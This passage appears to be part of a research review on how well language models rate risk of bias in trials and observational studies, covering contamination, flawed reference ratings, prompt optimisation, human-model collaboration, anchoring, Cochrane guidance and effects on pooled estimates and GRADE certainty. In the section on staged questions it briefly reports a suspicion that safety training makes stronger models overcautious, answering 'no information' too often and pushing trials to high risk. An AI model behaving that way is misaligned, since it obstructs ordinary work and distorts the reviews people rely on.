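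Software researchers have the same problem. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers 177 papers, of which only 58 discuss contamination (test data that were also in the training data). It recommends combining several safeguards, including test data created after the model's training ended, and notes that none is certain to work when the training data are secret.

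Another problem is that a model helped to make the reference ratings in some datasets. In the collection of 521 trial assessments by Chintalapati and colleagues, people completed 245 by hand and 276 with a model's help. If they accepted some of the model's suggestions, a similar model will score well on those 276 partly because it tends to make the same judgments, whether or not they are correct.

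### Has anyone run a clean test?

A clean test would use papers published after the model's training ended, so that no review in its training data could have rated them. At least two people would rate the papers without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers would settle on the prompt beforehand using other papers. They would also report how often the raters agreed before discussion.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing a model on trials it had not seen in training. They sampled 24 trials published in 2025 and tested Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024. They had trained the model further on 4,321 ratings from 199 reviews, so they compared titles, registry numbers and other details to confirm that this material included none of the 24 trials. Two reviewers with more than ten years' experience teaching evidence-based medicine made new ratings of the trials.

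The reviewers gave the same rating on 149 of 161 records (93%) before settling the rest. Agreeing on their criteria in advance probably helped. The trained Gemma 2 model matched the final ratings on 73% to 74% of records, and a program that always answered "low risk" would have matched 68%. So even in a fairly clean test, the model fell well short of a second experienced reviewer and beat the program by only five or six points. However, Gemma 2 is a small model, and the test covered only trials.

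No team appears to have tested models on observational studies published after the models' training ended, using new ratings from more than one expert. Adam and colleagues used new ratings, but their papers came from a literature search in March 2021, long before the models' training ended. Dubey and colleagues also used new ratings, but from only one expert.

### When the model and the reviewers differ, who is right?

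Human consensus ratings can be wrong, and many published ratings break Cochrane's own rules. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* checked 8,656 ratings from 575 Cochrane reviews against the Cochrane Handbook and found that 1,909 (22%) did not follow it. A model that followed the Handbook perfectly would be marked wrong on all of those if the published ratings were the answer key. Li and colleagues left selective reporting out of their test partly because earlier research had found most Cochrane ratings in that domain to be wrong. Even so, researchers testing models commonly use published ratings without checking them. Nyrhi and colleagues, for example, did not audit how the reviews behind their 200 trials had produced the ratings.

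Sahu criticised Eisele-Metzger's team for using Cochrane's ratings, and cited a comparison in which Cochrane's ratings and those of outside reviewers had a kappa of only 0.02. In *Response to: Five methodological considerations*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2026) argued that most Cochrane reviews are of high quality and that a purpose-built expert panel would have taken far more time and money. They also conceded that Cochrane's reviewers could write to the people who ran a trial, while Claude 2 saw the article and a compressed protocol. Because the two sides had different information, some of their disagreements are not errors by either side.

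Observational studies pose the same problem. When Lo and colleagues asked researchers about their own cohort studies, the researchers and the reviewers gave the same number of stars for comparability in 38 of 65 studies. They differed by the full two stars in nine studies, and kappa was 0.

The best way to find out whether the reviewers or the model is right is to have an expert re-judge their disagreements, as the PFAS specialist on Adam's team did. The specialist sided with the reviewers more often than with GPT-5-mini overall. On confounding, though, the specialist chose the reviewers' rating four times, the model's five times and a rating in between five times. The reviewers did better on blinding and incomplete outcome data, where the specialist upheld all six and 13 of 22 of their ratings, respectively.

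The reviewers put 25 of the 1,007 ratings on the high side of the scale, but the specialist's verdicts imply that between about 43 and 63 belonged there, if the ratings on which the reviewers and GPT-5-mini agreed were right. The reviewers would then have caught at most 40% of those and GPT-5-mini at least 84%. However, only about half of the ratings the model put on the high side would belong there. Near agreement with the corrected ratings would be about 95% for the model and 96% for the reviewers.

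This result is much better for the model than the paper's headline figures suggest, but it depends on the judgment of one unblinded specialist. A fluent argument may persuade an expert who would not have thought of it alone.

The evidence from trials suggests the opposite. When Eisele-Metzger's team rechecked the judgments on which Claude 2 differed most from Cochrane's reviewers, they never preferred Claude 2's. But Claude 2 is much older than GPT-5-mini and more lenient about missing information, which makes its disagreements less useful to a reviewer.

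Other teams have re-judged ratings without publishing a useful count. Dubey and colleagues had a second expert check every disagreement, but reported only which kinds of items were affected. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a workflow called otto-SR, whose developers built their reference standard by having blinded adjudicators recheck the original reviews' ratings of 345 studies. They reported an AC2 of 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. This is the right kind of design, but the headline results don't include how often the adjudicators overturned a reviewer or how well people did on the same task. AC2 also overstates a model's performance when most studies deserve the same rating, as it did in the PFAS test.

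A related method has worked for sorting abstracts, which is easier than judging bias. *Beyond human gold standards* re-examined abstracts where at least four models disagreed with a standard that two people had set and adjudicated, and this produced a better standard. Combinations of models then reached accuracy above 95%, better than the original human standard, on at least 85% of the abstracts. Here too, though, errors that models and people share stay in the standard.

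No published test seems to have had experts blindly re-judge the observational studies on which a model and human reviewers disagreed, then counted how often each was right. Such a test could easily be done by giving a specialist both ratings for each paper, with the reasons for them, in the same format and without showing which came from the model. Including some papers on which the two agreed would show how often both were wrong.

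### A standard outside human opinion

When someone has run a trial very like an observational study's target trial, researchers can compare the study's result with the trial's instead of relying only on reviewers' opinions as the standard. A study that deliberately copies a trial's design using observational data is called a target trial emulation. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, paired 106 results from such studies with the results of the trials they copied. They also had people rate the emulations with ROBINS-I.

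The correlation between the paired results was 0.58. It was 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design closely. The team also calculated a standardised difference for each pair:

z = (ln E − ln T) / √(SE_E² + SE_T²)

E is the emulation's risk ratio or similar measure, T is the trial's, and SE_E and SE_T are the standard errors of their logarithms. The team counted a pair as agreeing if z was between −1.96 and 1.96, which was true of 54 of the 62 close pairs (87%) and 30 of the other 44 (68%).

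In the velotrine cohort, the adjusted risk ratio was 0.70 and its standard error on the log scale would be about 0.075. Suppose a trial later finds a ratio of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.10. Then z is −2.85, and the two studies count as disagreeing. If the trial were smaller, with a standard error of 0.25, z would be only −1.37 and they would count as agreeing, although the cohort's estimate would be just as wrong. Agreement sometimes means only that the trial was too small to detect a problem.

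To test a model this way, researchers would have it rate each emulation on ROBINS-I, then check whether the gap, |ln E − ln T|, is larger for emulations rated serious than for those rated moderate, as it should be if the ratings track bias. Repeating the analysis with the human ratings would show whether the model or the people predicted the gaps better, without assuming that either set of ratings was right. No team appears to have done this.

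An emulation's result can differ from its trial's for reasons other than bias. Some trials have patients stop another medicine on entry or start treatment in hospital, which insurance records may not capture, and patients in the emulations were on average 2.5 years older. The emulations may also vary little in quality, because researchers who set out to copy a trial usually take more care than those who don't. Emulation papers often print the trial's result for comparison, so researchers would have to remove it before giving the paper to the model. Even then, the model might still reproduce a famous trial's result from its training data.

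With only 106 pairs from 49 studies, even a real link between ratings and gaps could be hard to detect. More pairs will come slowly, because 446 of the 541 papers that Wang, Tang and colleagues excluded at full text had emulated hypothetical trials, which have no result to compare against. Planting flaws in papers, as Zhang and colleagues did in economics, avoids this shortage of pairs but tests only the flaws someone thought to plant.

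### Old models, small samples and missing papers

Publication takes so long that most results describe models that few people still use:

| Test | Model | When the team ran it | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | February 2024 | 2025 |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | December 2024 to February 2025 | September 2026 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 and three others | March to May 2025 | March 2026 |
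| Adam and colleagues | Gemini 3, as a check on GPT-5-mini | January 2026 | November 2026 |

The newest models tested on observational studies are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By December 2026 the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and nobody has published a comparison that includes them. They may do better, just as ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o on the same trials, so the low ROBINS-I scores may understate what current models can do. But papers and ratings that were new to a model in 2025 may be in its successor's training data, so researchers need to test each generation on new papers. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues recommend that teams plan for repeat tests and publish the model version, run date, prompts and data.

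Small samples add uncertainty. With 30 studies and 80% agreement on a rating, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. To reliably distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70%, researchers would need roughly 290 studies for each, or fewer if both models rate the same ones. Nyrhi and colleagues chose 100 trials per tool to detect a difference in kappa of 0.15, but their four models' kappas on RoB 2 differed by at most 0.07.

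Estimates of sensitivity to high risk are much more uncertain, because they use only the studies rated high risk. ChatGPT-o3 flagged five of the 11 trials that Gandhi's panel rated high risk, or 45%, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 17% to 77%.

Copyright limits which papers researchers can test. Pierre and Reinhart could use fewer than 15% of their 170 cohort studies. Adam and colleagues kept the 128 open-access papers out of 139, but they warn that open-access studies may differ from others in funding, design and quality, all of which affect the risk of bias. A model is also most likely to have read freely available papers in training, so they may be the worst ones for testing how it assesses studies it hasn't seen.

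## Do better prompts, staged questions or human checks fix the errors?

Better prompts and staged questions have improved some of the ratings models give to randomised trials, mostly on points a paper states outright. Human checks catch more errors, but they use up much of the time the model saves, and researchers have barely studied whether seeing a rating first biases reviewers towards it. Few teams have tried any of these remedies on observational studies.

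To rate a study, a model finds the relevant passage, judges what it means for the risk of bias, and applies the instrument's rule to turn its judgements into a rating. Help with one step can't repair errors in another, so the right fix depends on which step the errors come from.

### Where the accuracy goes

Chintalapati and colleagues built ROBoto2, a web tool that does the three steps separately. For each RoB 2 signalling question, a search program finds the paragraphs of the trial report closest in meaning to it, and a language model answers from those paragraphs. A reviewer can correct the answers, and ordinary code then applies the official flow charts to them. The team scored four models on 245 trials that experts had rated by hand, counting "probably yes" as "yes" and "probably no" as "no".

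The search program often missed the passage that the experts had marked. That passage was among its top three paragraphs 46% of the time and its top ten 68% of the time, compared with 27% and 53% for a keyword search. Models that could take in the whole paper did better without any search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, had an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.60 when it was given one paragraph, 0.65 with three and 0.71 with the full paper.

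But finding the passage was not the main problem, because Claude scored only 0.66 even when the researchers gave it the exact passage that the experts had marked. This score covers a different and much smaller set of questions, since the experts had marked passages for only about 440 of some 4,400 answers. One passage also may not contain everything a reviewer used. Still, Claude got a large share of answers wrong even with the right text, so it was losing accuracy at the judgement step. The PFAS test by Adam and colleagues also suggests this, since people had picked the passages there too.

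Small errors in judgement then add up when the rule combines the answers. Huang and colleagues report that Claude got 83% of signalling questions right but only 65% to 74% of domain ratings. If a domain rating depended on three answers and all three had to be right, 83% accuracy on each answer would make about 57% of the ratings right. The real figures are higher because some wrong answers don't change the rating.

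### Staged questions, with the rule run in code

Running the rule in code guarantees that the rating follows from the answers, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Suppose a trial report doesn't mention whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received which treatment. A human reviewer who knows how such trials usually work might answer "probably no", and the domain can still come out at low risk. A model that answers "no information" must then judge whether such knowledge could have influenced the measurement and whether it probably did. If it answers "no information" to both, the flow chart gives high risk.

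Models differ widely in how often they give that answer. The published error counts imply these rates:

| Who answered | Share of answers that were "no information" |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% |

Chintalapati and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the stronger models too cautious, but they didn't test this. GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem, answering yes or no where the experts had found no information to base an answer on. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no substantial difference to any model.

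On a separate batch of 276 trials, the pipeline rated 101 at high risk of bias without human corrections, while human raters who could edit its answers rated only 47 that way. A review team that used the uncorrected ratings would have excluded or downgraded about twice as many trials.

The closest test on observational studies is by Wang and colleagues, whose agents followed the structure of ROBINS-I but still agreed poorly with the human reviewers. A team could easily build a staged pipeline from the flow charts in version 2 of the tool, but if the model answered too cautiously about confounding, the pipeline could rate a whole batch of studies at serious risk of bias.

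### Letting a program write the prompt

Small changes in wording can change a model's ratings, and teams that write prompts by hand seldom explain how they chose them. In *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) instead refined their prompts with an optimisation program called GEPA. One model rates example passages using a draft prompt. A second model examines the first model's reasoning and mistakes, then rewrites the prompt. The program keeps the most promising drafts and repeats the process.

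The team supplied 30 rated examples for each domain of the original Cochrane tool, split evenly between low, unclear and high risk. They then tested the finished prompts on 100 trials from ten published meta-analyses. With GPT-5 Nano as the rater and GPT-5 mini as the rewriter, the results were:

| Domain | Agreement with the published ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 80% | 0.60 |
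| Allocation concealment | 59% | 0.30 |
| Blinding of participants | 59% | 0.39 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 47% | 0.19 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 30% | 0.11 |
| Selective reporting | 39% | −0.04 |
| Other bias | 30% | 0.02 |

Random guessing among three ratings would be right a third of the time. The optimised prompts did no better than that in two domains and barely better in another. They worked best on how researchers generated the random sequence, which a paper either describes or doesn't.

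The team also compared its optimised prompts with three hand-written prompts from other researchers, running all of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The optimised prompts had the highest median agreement, at 59%, compared with 38% to 49% for the hand-written ones. Much of that lead came from random sequence generation and selective reporting, where the optimised prompts beat the best hand-written prompt by 30 to 40 percentage points.

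Claude's agreement with the published reviews on selective reporting rose to 78% with the optimised prompts, but always answering "low" would have scored 89%, because the reviews had rated 89 of the 100 trials low risk. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak argue that raw agreement is a better guide than kappa when ratings are this lopsided. But the near-zero kappa suggests that Claude could barely tell the other 11 trials apart from the rest.

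The comparison also put the hand-written prompts at a disadvantage. Two of them ask for one of four answers, and the team counted "probably yes" and "probably no" as "unclear". But at least one of these prompts came from a test in which those answers counted as low and high risk, respectively. The third prompt was written for a different tool, RoB 2.

Agreement on incomplete outcome data was 39% with the optimised prompts, compared with 55% to 68% with the hand-written ones. The optimiser probably produced too strict a standard. The team points out that the models saw only text, while human reviewers could count dropouts from a paper's flow diagram, but that can't explain the gap between the prompts because Claude worked from the same trials under the same conditions each time.

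The models were generally stricter than the published reviews. Where they disagreed, the models had usually answered "unclear" instead of low or high because the paper lacked some explicit detail. In one trial, the researchers allocated women using "pre-labelled envelopes", which the reviewers accepted as low risk. The model answered "unclear" because nothing showed that the envelopes were sealed, opaque or numbered, and the team agreed with the model. So some of the disagreement reflects lax human ratings.

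Optimising the prompts for all seven domains with the GPT-5 models cost about $6, and rating a paper afterwards cost a fraction of a cent. Finding 30 trustworthy examples per domain is harder. Nobody seems to have tried prompt optimisation on observational studies, and it would be poorly suited to confounding. An optimiser can learn that envelopes should be opaque because this is true of every trial, but the confounders that matter change with each review question. For the velotrine cohort, writing "kidney function" into the prompt would help more.

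### Several models, or a model and a person

Another remedy is to treat disagreement as a warning. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, April 2024) tested five models on three instruments. PRISMA checks how well a systematic review reports its methods, AMSTAR checks how rigorous those methods were, and PRECIS-2 rates how closely a randomised trial resembles ordinary care. The models applied PRISMA and AMSTAR to 112 systematic reviews and PRECIS-2 to 56 trials. Two people had already rated all of these and agreed on the final ratings.

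The team tried two designs. In the first, they pooled repeated ratings from all five models, accepted a rating when enough of them matched, and left the rest to a person. In the second, one person and one model each rated every item, and a second person was needed only where they differed. The accuracy figures in the last two columns cover only the accepted ratings.

| Instrument | One person | Best single model | Models combined (share left to a person) | One person and one model (share left to a second person) |
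|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 75–88% (4–74%) | 89–96% (25–35%) |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 74–89% (6–84%) | 91–95% (27–30%) |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 64–79% (18–88%) | 80–86% (71–76%) |

Combining models helped little or not at all when they left few ratings to a person. On PRISMA, accuracy rose from the best single model's 70% to 75% with 4% of ratings left to a person, while on AMSTAR it stayed at 74% with 6% left. Larger gains came only when the models left most ratings to a person, and they had to leave 84% of AMSTAR items undecided to match a single person. Pairing a person with a model worked better. On AMSTAR, a second person would have had to check fewer than a third of the items, and about 4% to 7% of all items would have contained unnoticed errors. These figures somewhat overstate how well the pairing works, because the person's own ratings had helped form the consensus.

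The saving is also smaller than the share of items suggests, because a second reviewer has to read the paper to settle even one item. If 28% of items need a second opinion and the disagreements fall at random, about 3% of papers would have no disagreement on any of AMSTAR's 11 items (0.72¹¹). Disagreements probably cluster in badly reported papers, so the true figure would be higher, but the second reviewer would still have to read most papers.

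The model and the person disagreed on nearly three-quarters of the items in PRECIS-2, the instrument that depends most on judgement. Disagreement would probably be similar with ROBINS-I. If a model matches the human overall rating on 40% of studies at best, around 60% would go to a second person. Disagreement also wouldn't flag a study where the person and the model had both overlooked kidney function.

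The models Woelfle tested are old, and newer ones would surely leave fewer ratings to the second person. But no published test of either design on risk of bias in observational studies reports both the share of ratings left to a person and the errors that went uncaught.

### What job should the human have?

Hasan and colleagues proposed their framework for using models in systematic reviews partly to make teams answer this question in advance. The team first explains why it is using a model. It then writes a protocol covering the task, the choice of model, the prompt, how the papers will be entered, the human's role and the measures of success. The team revises the protocol as problems emerge during execution, then reports what it did. The framework also sorts review work into selection, extraction, judgement, analysis and narration, and classes rating risk of bias as judgement.

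The framework is sensible as a checklist, but a team using it should revise its prompt on one set of papers and measure success on another.

Hasan's team wanted the human reviewer to rate the paper without relying on the model's answer. In many tools, including ROBoto2, the model instead writes a first draft that the reviewer corrects. Correcting a draft is quicker, and the quotations in it can save a good deal of searching. But this gives up the main benefit of a second rater, which is that two raters who work separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

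A model could also settle disagreements between two human reviewers. It would then decide only the cases that people found hardest, and because there are four possible ratings, its rating might match neither reviewer's. Tests of models in this role are hard to find.

### Do reviewers drift towards the model's rating?

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Chintalapati and colleagues cite earlier research that found it among people labelling data with a language model's help. They acknowledge that it could have affected their own 276 assisted assessments, but leave measuring it to later work.

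Their published figures do allow a rough check. Reviewers kept the model's answer to 58% of the signalling questions. On the 245 trials that experts had rated without seeing any suggestions, the same model, GPT-3.5, had an F1 score of 0.55 on the headline measure and 0.70 averaged across domains in a similar set-up. So reviewers kept the suggestions about as often as one would expect if they had judged for themselves. Two reviewers who both used the tool's suggestions on 20 papers agreed with a kappa of only 0.40, so the suggestions hadn't led them to the same answers.

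This is weak evidence. The trials differed, and a change from "yes" to "probably yes" may count as a replacement in one figure but not the other. GPT-3.5 was also wrong often enough to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers may find it harder to overrule a model that is usually right and gives fluent reasons, and the experts in the test by Xia and colleagues saw answers from such a model before they settled the reference standard.

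In an experiment with RobotReviewer, a machine-learning system older than today's chatbots, 41 volunteers each rated four trials with the original Cochrane tool. For two of the trials, they saw the system's suggested ratings and highlighted text on screen. They accepted 301 of 328 suggestions (92%), but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the suggestions were good or the volunteers deferred to them.

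A better experiment would give reviewers some deliberately wrong ratings, such as "moderate" for a study that did not adjust for its main confounder, and compare their final ratings with those of reviewers who saw no suggested ratings. Nobody appears to have done this for observational studies.

### How much time is left after checking?

Estimates of time saved usually leave out the time people need to check the model's ratings. Huang and colleagues timed their model at 1.9 minutes per trial and their human reviewers at 31.5 minutes, a saving of 94%, but the 1.9 minutes covers only producing the ratings.

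People saved much less time when they had to confirm each rating. The RobotReviewer volunteers averaged 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without, a difference of 8%, although the researchers estimated a larger saving, with a relative time of 0.75. Reviewers using ROBoto2 said they spent the time they saved looking for better evidence. This may have improved their assessments, but the ROBoto2 team measured neither the time nor the quality.

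A language model may save a reviewer almost no time on a confounding rating if the reviewer checks the rating properly. They can confirm a quotation about adjustment in seconds, but to find out whether the study failed to adjust for an important variable, they have to do most of the thinking the model was supposed to do.

### What Cochrane and its partners allow

Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position statement in October 2025 that allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review (Flemyng et al., 2025). Reviewers remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including risk-of-bias assessments and GRADE ratings. They should give the tool's name, version and date of use, the evidence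 that it works, and any financial interest they have in it.

The four organisations also support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the first version appeared in September 2024 and that the group expanded it into three papers in 2025. The papers cover the duties of reviewers, methodologists, organisations and developers; how to build and evaluate tools; and how to choose them. Thomas and Hair warn that good reference ratings for risk of bias take a long time to produce, and that a person often has to read a model's errors to tell how serious they are.

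*Right tool, right job* (Flemyng, June 2026) explains how this applies to language models. The current recommendation for every tool based on them is to "proceed with mitigations", so none is yet approved for use without further checks. Reasons to stop include a lack of published validation in a relevant setting and claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. The second reason would rule out a tool like MetaSLR if the only evidence for it were the test by Dubey and colleagues, who work for the company behind it.

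Under the guidance, reviewers who use a tool to draft text can simply check that its output is correct. For quality assessment, Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, tell teams to validate the tool within their own review by testing whether it performs well on that review's papers. This is sensible because scores change so much from one sample to the next, but small reviews will struggle to do it. If a model matches the reviewers on 16 of 20 studies, its true agreement rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

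There is also no agreed level of accuracy that AI ratings must reach. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people with an interest in the field, who typically expected AI risk-of-bias ratings to be 90% accurate. The questions confused some respondents, and 90% is out of reach if accuracy means matching another review, since two published reviews give the same overall ROBINS-I rating only 63% of the time.

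Cochrane's own large test, CESAR, will not settle the matter soon because it covers screening and data extraction, not risk of bias, though its design allows the team to add other stages of a review later. It will compare two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with ordinary human work in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The design, which Gartlehner describes in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, is strong. The team will time each task until someone has verified the output, and will drop a tool if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain major errors. It will also trace how errors affect the pooled results and certainty ratings, which Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, says no one has yet quantified.

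## Would automated reviews amplify weak observational findings?

Automated reviews could amplify weak findings, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. A study's risk-of-bias rating helps determine whether reviewers pool its result with others and how certain they are of the combined estimate, so a model that rates a confounded study as sound can push a review towards a false conclusion. Cochrane's handbook chapter on non-randomised studies warns that a misleading estimate from a review may harm patients more than having no estimate, and that reviewing poor evidence can make better research less likely. Human reviewers also let weak studies through, so an automated review amplifies a weak finding only if it gives the finding more weight than a human review would.

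### From a rating to a pooled result

Reviewers using ROBINS-I should leave out results at critical risk of bias, but they can choose whether to pool those at serious risk. Moore and colleagues suggest that a team could pool them, then run a sensitivity analysis with only the studies at low or moderate risk to see whether the conclusion changes. If a model rates a confounded study moderate when it should be critical, the study is included in both the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis.

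To pool risk ratios, reviewers usually average their logarithms, giving each study a weight:

pooled ln RR = Σ(w × ln RR) / Σw, where w = 1/SE²

SE is the standard error, which measures random error only. A large study therefore gets a large weight however biased it is.

Suppose three cohort studies test whether a sleeping pill raises the risk of death, and in fact it doesn't. Two recruited patients at clinics that measured frailty carefully. The third used insurance files and adjusted only for a frailty code that doctors had entered for half of the frail patients. In the earlier frailty example, a similar adjustment left a false risk ratio of 1.35.

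| Study | Risk ratio | ln RR | SE | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic cohort A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100 | 18% |
| Clinic cohort B | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 64 | 11% |
| Insurance cohort | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 400 | 71% |

This method, called a fixed-effect analysis, assumes that all the studies estimate the same effect. Pooling all three cohorts gives a risk ratio of 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.35, so the pill appears to raise the risk of death by about a quarter. Without the insurance cohort, the risk ratio is 1.02 (0.87 to 1.19), so the apparent increase depends on that cohort's risk-of-bias rating.

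Cochrane recommends a random-effects analysis as the default for non-randomised studies. This analysis allows the true effect to differ between studies by adding the estimated variance between them (0.028 here) to each study's SE². The weights become more equal, and the insurance cohort's share falls from 71% to 40%. The pooled result for all three cohorts is now 1.14 (0.92 to 1.42). This is inconclusive, which is better than a false alarm, but the estimate is still too high.

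Random effects offer much less protection when there are many weak studies. Suppose five more teams analyse other insurers' files with the same poor frailty code, and each finds the same 1.35 with the same standard error. The random-effects result becomes 1.31 (1.25 to 1.38), and the two clinic cohorts together have only 10% of the weight. I², the estimated share of variation between results that isn't due to chance, falls from 78% to 43%. A reviewer who treated disagreement between studies as a sign of trouble would be less worried. Cochrane notes that agreement between studies doesn't rule out bias, because they may all share the same one.

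### Where GRADE starts

GRADE is the most widely used system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers assign a starting level, then lower it for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias or evidence that only indirectly answers the question. They occasionally raise it, for example when the effect is very large.

In GRADE, evidence from randomised trials traditionally starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this rule because some confounding may remain after any adjustment. *GRADE guidelines 18* (Schünemann, Cuello and colleagues, 2019) instead starts observational evidence at high when reviewers use ROBINS-I. That tool already assesses confounding, so starting at low would count the same problem twice.

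Guyatt and colleagues expect the two approaches to reach the same certainty rating, and Cochrane notes that evidence from non-randomised studies usually ends up at low or very low. But with ROBINS-I, reaching that rating depends on the raters spotting the confounding. Suppose a review team takes off one level when most of the weight comes from studies at moderate risk of bias, and two levels when it comes from studies at serious risk. If a model rates the insurance cohort moderate when it should be serious, the sleeping pill evidence ends at moderate certainty instead of low. Under the traditional rule, the same mistake could not raise the certainty above low unless the team added a level for some other reason.

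A model could also change the certainty level at which teams start rating observational evidence. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* explains that ROBINS-I is the only tool for non-randomised studies that the GRADE Working Group accepts as rigorous enough to start at high, and that it takes a lot of staff time and epidemiological expertise. Teams without the time or expertise have often used the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale and started at low. If a model can fill in ROBINS-I in a few minutes, those teams could start at high without the expertise that was supposed to justify it.

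Reviewers already differ on how much certainty to assign to non-randomised evidence. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a 2026 review of health insurance in China, used ROBINS-I and started its non-randomised evidence at high certainty. *Continuous vs interrupted direct oral anticoagulants for minimal bleeding-risk surgical procedures*, from the same year, used ROBINS-I version 2 but described evidence from non-randomised studies as typically low certainty.

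Guyatt and colleagues also have a rule for reviews that mix sound and unsound studies. Reviewers first rate each study as having a low or high risk of bias. If the low-risk studies provide substantial evidence and their results differ importantly from those of the high-risk studies, reviewers use only the low-risk studies. In the sleeping pill example, this would give the correct answer of 1.02 if the insurance cohort had been rated high-risk. If a model rated it low-risk, the rule would exclude nothing.

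A study correctly judged high risk for confounding may still be rated low risk overall, because review teams set different thresholds for calling a whole study high risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of stomach-bleeding drugs that required one high-risk item, a review of red meat that required two out of seven, and a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures that required three out of eight. The insurance cohort has only one flaw, so it would count as low risk under the last two thresholds. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and anything higher questionable.

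### How human reviewers already err

*Misuse of ROBINS-I Tool May Underestimate Risk of Bias in Non-Randomized Studies* (GRADE Working Group, 2021) reports that Igelström and colleagues examined 124 systematic reviews that used ROBINS-I and were published in about two months of 2020. Of the 90 reviews that gave both domain and overall ratings, 18 (20%) broke the rule that a study's overall rating can't be better than its worst domain. Of all 124 reviews, 24 (19%) included studies at critical risk of bias in their synthesis. Nine of those put them into a meta-analysis, and the others discussed them alongside the rest of the evidence.

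Weaker reviews gave more favourable ratings. Igelström's team scored each review with the AMSTAR 2 checklist and estimated that reviews with critically low scores rated 57% of their studies at low or moderate risk of bias, compared with 31% in reviews with moderate or high scores. The better reviews were also about twice as likely to rate a study at critical risk of bias. The team found no sign that the weaker reviews covered topics with sounder studies. A more likely explanation is that less experienced reviewers overlook subtle problems.

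Most of the reviewers did not use their own risk-of-bias ratings. In 86 of the 124 reviews (69%), they did not mention risk of bias when they synthesized the evidence, and only seven reviews excluded studies because of it. A bad automated rating could therefore do only limited harm, because in most of these reviews no rating would have changed the conclusion. But these reviews were also already giving weak studies full weight.

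*The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues, 2025) covers 492 reviews from the second half of 2022. Only one met all ten criteria that the researchers took from the guidance. 20% listed the confounders that mattered for their question, and 1% described a target trial. Of the 476 reviews that reported ROBINS-I results, 36 (8%) let readers match the ratings to the results in the pooled analysis. Some teams may have done this work without reporting it, but readers who can't match a rating to a result can't use it to check whether that result should have been pooled.

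So the standard an automated review has to meet is lower than the guidance suggests. A model that missed some confounding could still do less harm than a typical published review, depending on which errors it made and how often other reviews repeated them.

### Errors that many reviews share

Suppose three teams separately review the sleeping pill, and each has a 30% chance of missing the frailty problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so a guideline panel that reads all three reviews will almost certainly see the problem raised.

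Now suppose all three teams use the same model, and it consistently misses 30% of such problems. All three reviews will miss the same ones, so the chance that no review reports a given problem to the panel rises from 2.7% to 30%. The panel might even be reassured that the reviews agree. This is an extreme case, because human errors aren't independent (later teams can read earlier teams' ratings) and models don't always repeat themselves. But the models that Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested on ROBINS-I usually repeated their domain ratings, and errors that stable would recur from one review to the next.

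Teams could also share errors through their lists of confounders. Cochrane advises reviewers not to draw the list only from the studies under review, because researchers may simply measure the confounders that earlier researchers measured. If a model draws up the list from the included papers, or from training data made up largely of similar papers, it could omit the same confounders those papers omit.

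### Large numbers of similar papers

Observational studies are becoming much easier to produce. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that used the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The survey interviews and examines a new sample of around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and free software lets researchers download the results directly into their analysis programs.

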